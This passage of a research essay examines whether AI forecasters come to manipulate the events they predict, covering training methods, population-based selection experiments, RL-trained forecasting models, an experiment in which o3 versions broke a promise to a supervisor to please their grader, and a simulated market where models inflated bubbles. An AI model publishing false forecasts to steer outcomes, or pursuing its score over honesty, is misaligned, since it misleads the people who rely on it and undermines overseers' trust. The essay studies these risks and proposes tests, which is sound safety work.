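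The formula for the slope of the expected score leads to the same conclusion. On fixed data, the model's report doesn't affect the outcome, so f′(p) is zero. The term that rewards influence, f′(p)g(p), is then also zero, even without a stop-gradient.

Sceptics about manipulation extend this argument to models whose outputs do affect later data. Suppose a forecaster could make next month's questions easy by wrongly announcing a bank run today. If the training software compares today's forecast only with today's outcome, it treats the announcement as an error and corrects it. The forecaster scores higher next month because the questions are easier, but those scores don't reinforce the announcement.

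Whether a trained forecaster exploits its influence depends on the training method. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate how to adjust a neural network, follows only the calculations inside the model. Byrnes points out that if a model happens to develop a way to tamper with the answer, backpropagation is as likely to drop the trick as to keep it. Trial-and-error training would keep the trick and improve it, because it repeats whatever scored well, regardless of why.

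### A model that knows people are listening

Byrnes had earlier worried that even a model trained only to predict might choose answers for their effects, because predicting the next word often requires some idea of what comes later. Suppose a model must say which of two banks is in trouble, and its operators will then give it news articles about the bank it names. It assigns a 60% probability to Bank A and 40% to Bank B. Articles about A are so hard to predict that even the most likely one has only a 10% chance of appearing, while the most likely article about B has a 90% chance.

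If the model judges the name alone, it answers A. If it searches for the most likely combination of name and article, it answers B, because the probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A. It has then chosen its answer partly for the answer's effect. The search causes this, even though the model's probabilities are fine. A model that draws its answer from those probabilities one word at a time names A in 60% of cases, however confusing the articles are.

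Byrnes describes the mistake as backwards reasoning. A model that learns that A leads to confusing articles should expect more confusing articles, not lower its estimate for A. He now thinks this is one of many reasoning errors that a model would probably eventually stop making, though it still undermines any claim that predictive training can never lead to manipulation.

A more general argument, which doesn't rely on a mistake, is that training shapes a very capable predictor's huge number of small decisions, such as which inputs to examine and which calculations to run, to improve accuracy. If the predictor then discovers that people act on its forecasts, it might naturally use that to improve accuracy too. Training on fixed data would not have discouraged this, because its forecasts could not affect the outcomes in that data.

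Sceptics argue that training would produce clumsy planners before skilled ones. A clumsy planner would sometimes try to influence an outcome that was already fixed and lose accuracy, and training would correct it. Those who expect trained forecasters to exploit their influence reply that a planner too weak to notice the opportunity to do so behaves just like an honest predictor, and that one strong enough to notice it could also tell when it was in training.

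A model that predicts perfectly in training and produces gibberish after release would fit the training data as well as a hidden planner would, but few people expect training to produce such a model. So fitting the data is not evidence for or against a hidden planner. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* suggests that a model trained on historical data may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs without learning to use those forecasts to optimise outcomes. That seems the more likely result for today's forecasters, but it is a guess about how training generalises that only experiments can check.

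### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a motive

Experimenters can't just look for forecasts that come true because people believed them. Byrnes gives an example in which a model follows share prices while people secretly watch what it expects. They buy when it expects a share to rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall. The model's forecasts of falls therefore fail much more often than its forecasts of rises, and it gradually stops forecasting falls.

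The model ends up making self-fulfilling forecasts, although its training never rewarded influence, because it has drawn a reasonable conclusion from misleading data. One of Byrnes's remedies is to tell the model what people saw and did, so that it can learn that the price rose because they bought the shares. Penalising manipulation would be the wrong response, because the model isn't choosing its forecasts for their effects.

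### Four routes to exploitation

Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to:

- The model searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score. Its designers may have built in the search, or the model may have learned it.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among forecasters, such as competition between companies.
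- A model trained entirely on historical data keeps aiming for accuracy after release, when it knows that it can affect the outcome.
- Developers start building powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradients.

The best evidence concerns selection among forecasters.

### When selection restores the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests in which a learner can improve its results either by doing the task or by changing the data it will receive later. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, copies of the best-performing 20% replace the worst-performing 20%, and the procedure randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

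In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but lets the learner predict the first number perfectly at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts just above 0.5 for the second number has a total expected squared error of just over 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for an honest one.

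Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited their influence, as the sceptics would expect, but those trained with population-based training often did. The loss function was the same, and each learner still adjusted itself only to reduce its current error. But learners that happened to predict above 0.5 had lower errors later, so the selection step copied them. Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections made exploitation more common.

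The other test shows that setting an agent to maximise only its immediate reward may not stop it from acting to increase later rewards. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent that ignores the future should therefore always defect, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

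Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, also led to cooperation, even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would have earned a higher reward in any given round.

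Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up some accuracy to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to the learner that replaces it. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

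The fix didn't work well in a more complex simulation, in which a system recommends news articles. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and their loyalty to the service rises or falls depending on whether they like the recommendations. With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, population-based training made the system more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra drift appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation to always produce some drift, so their finding is that selection increases it.

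Context swapping would not prevent the bank run either. It removes benefits that arrive at a later step, but a forecaster that says a run is certain gets its higher score on the same question.

Selection also needs enough data to tell a manipulative forecaster from a lucky one. In the bank example, the manipulator outscores the honest 10% forecaster by an average of 0.072 per question, but chance makes individual scores vary far more than that. By a rough calculation, the manipulator would have a 95% chance of being ahead if each forecaster answered about 230 independent questions of this kind. In the coin example, where forecasts have much less influence and the advantage is only 0.008, the same calculation gives about 20,000 questions each. A company that picks forecasters by their track records is therefore likely to favour manipulation only if its forecasts have a lot of influence or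 it has a very large number of results.

### How developers train forecasters now

Developers now use reinforcement learning on questions with known answers to train language models to forecast. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. One language model wrote the questions, and another removed unclear ones and clues that gave away the answer. After this filtering, 52,183 of roughly 745,000 questions remained.

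The model being trained, which has 8 billion parameters, gives its best answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

- 1 + 2q − q² for a right answer,
- −q² for a wrong one.

The 1 is a bonus for accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score. When Chandak and colleagues left out the bonus, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0025 under the Brier part alone, so guessing added little reward. The bonus raises the expected reward to 0.0525, and including it cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

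This reward would favour steering events if the model could influence them. A right answer earns 1 + 2q more than a wrong one, so the model always does better if the person it names gets the job. An honest forecast that gives someone a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.56. If publishing that person's name raised the chance to 50%, the expected reward for an honest forecast would rise to 0.75.

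A model can't learn from its training questions that forecasts influence people, because the outcomes of those questions don't depend on its answers. More questions of this kind wouldn't change that. The model may still learn it from news articles, which describe bank runs and reactions to opinion polls, but the reward never depends on whether it uses that knowledge.

Tests on past events can't reveal steering either. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) evaluates AI trading agents by replaying the recorded orders, trades and final results of real prediction markets. An agent can lose money in such a replay, but it can't influence the events it bets on, such as elections, because they have already happened.

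The incentive could return if developers continued training on the results of published forecasts, depending on how they compared rewards. Chandak and colleagues' algorithm draws several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose developers published one forecast from a group and scored the whole group on the resulting outcome. If the group's forecasts were nearly the same, a more predictable outcome would raise all their scores about equally, and the comparison would cancel most of the gain, much as Hudson's competition does. If developers instead compared each published forecast with forecasts on other questions, a forecast that made its own outcome more predictable would get full credit for the gain. This follows from the algebra but still needs testing on a real forecaster.

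### Models that pursue the score

Hudson's route from historical data requires a model that pursues a high score and continues to do so in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that some models do this. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents the process that scores its outputs, called the grader, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

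A reward-seeking model is hard to spot when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They did not put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

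They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run with no safety training. In one test, a model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
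| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader's preferences on matters such as programming style. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so training had not just made the models more responsive to instructions in general. Other researchers had trained a separate model to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

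These results weaken the sceptical case, which assumes that training adjusts a model towards observed answers. Forecasters like Chandak and colleagues' also go through reinforcement learning, which can produce models that pursue the score itself. If such a model believed that someone would later score its published forecasts against real events, it would have a reason to influence those events.

Breaking a promise is still very different from causing a bank run. The o3 versions changed their own behaviour to suit a grader, whereas a forecaster exploiting its influence would have to work out how thousands of strangers will react to a number and publish a false one for its effect on them. Højmark and colleagues also did not test forecasting, and safety training might have changed how the o3 versions behaved. Williams and colleagues' chatbots did learn to manipulate people, but those people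 also rated the chatbots.

A reward-seeking forecaster's behaviour would also depend on what it believed about the scoring. If it believed that only hidden forecasts counted, it would do best to answer honestly. If it expected nobody to score it after release, the reward would give it no reason to influence outcomes, but its behaviour might be hard to predict.

### The nearest experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests whether a language model steers real or simulated events to suit its forecasts. The nearest is a simulated market by Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*. Six language models repeatedly forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and their forecasts set the price:

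price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the asset is worth given its dividends and the interest rate. Higher forecasts push the price up. Each model earns up to 1,300 points per period for accuracy, and nothing if its forecast is off by 7 or more.

When all six forecasters were copies of one model, five of the 15 models tested produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Four of these did so every time. When Saxena and colleagues mixed six different models, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own.

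Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 in a market of its own copies. When it was placed among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that reliably produces bubbles, it stopped forecasting 60, started predicting what the others would forecast and followed the trend. It earned an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen models, and made the market more volatile.

A model rewarded for accuracy can therefore help to inflate a bubble. But Gemini could have done this by anticipating the other forecasters, without trying to move the price. The market still gives models a small incentive to steer the price, because each new forecast affects the current price, which determines the score of the model's previous forecast. A model whose previous forecast was 3 too high could raise its new forecast slightly to pull the price towards the previous one.

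The gain is tiny, though. If the new forecast would otherwise have been exactly right, the best adjustment is about half a unit, which earns roughly 6 extra points out of a possible 1,300. The models also had no access to the price formula. Even a forecaster determined to manipulate would therefore have had little incentive to show it in this market.

### One set of facts, two scoring rules

A better test would use two strictly proper scoring rules under which an honest forecaster's best report is the same but a manipulative forecaster's best report differs. The setup from the first section works well if an audience of simulated traders or paid volunteers replaces the coin. Suppose the event's probability is 0.7 if nobody sees a forecast and 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5) after a forecast of p is published. The only self-consistent forecast is then 0.75.

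One rule, the Brier part of Chandak and colleagues' reward, pays a forecaster who gives an event probability p 2p − p² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. The mirror-image rule pays −(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. The first rule gives the forecaster an incentive to make the event happen, and the second gives it an incentive to prevent the event.

| Forecaster | Hidden forecast, either rule | Published forecast, first rule | Published forecast, mirror-image rule |
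|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Score-maximising | 70% | 100% | 67% |

A forecaster that exploits its influence would change its published forecast by 33 percentage points when the rule changed, but keep its hidden forecast the same. If both forecasts changed, the model would probably have misunderstood the rules. An honest forecaster that ignored its influence might publish 70% instead of 75%, but would do so under both rules. The experimenters would compare forecasts directly, so they wouldn't need thousands of outcomes to average out chance. To keep the model from recognising a test, they could teach it the rule through invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did.

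Experimenters should start with a model trained only on resolved questions. If its published forecasts already depended on the rule, training on historical data would be enough to produce exploitation, and the sceptics would be wrong about the case that matters most today. If the forecasts did not depend on the rule, the experimenters could train one copy further on the results of its own published forecasts and another only on the results of hidden forecasts, then repeat the test at several stages. If a gap between the rules grew only in the first copy, that would show that the danger comes from training on the results of published forecasts, which developers can avoid.

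A model might also pass because it can't predict how its audience will respond to a forecast. The experimenters should therefore ask each model separately how likely the event would be after a published forecast of 90%. The correct answer is 78%. If a model can't work this out, an honest result from it is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do.
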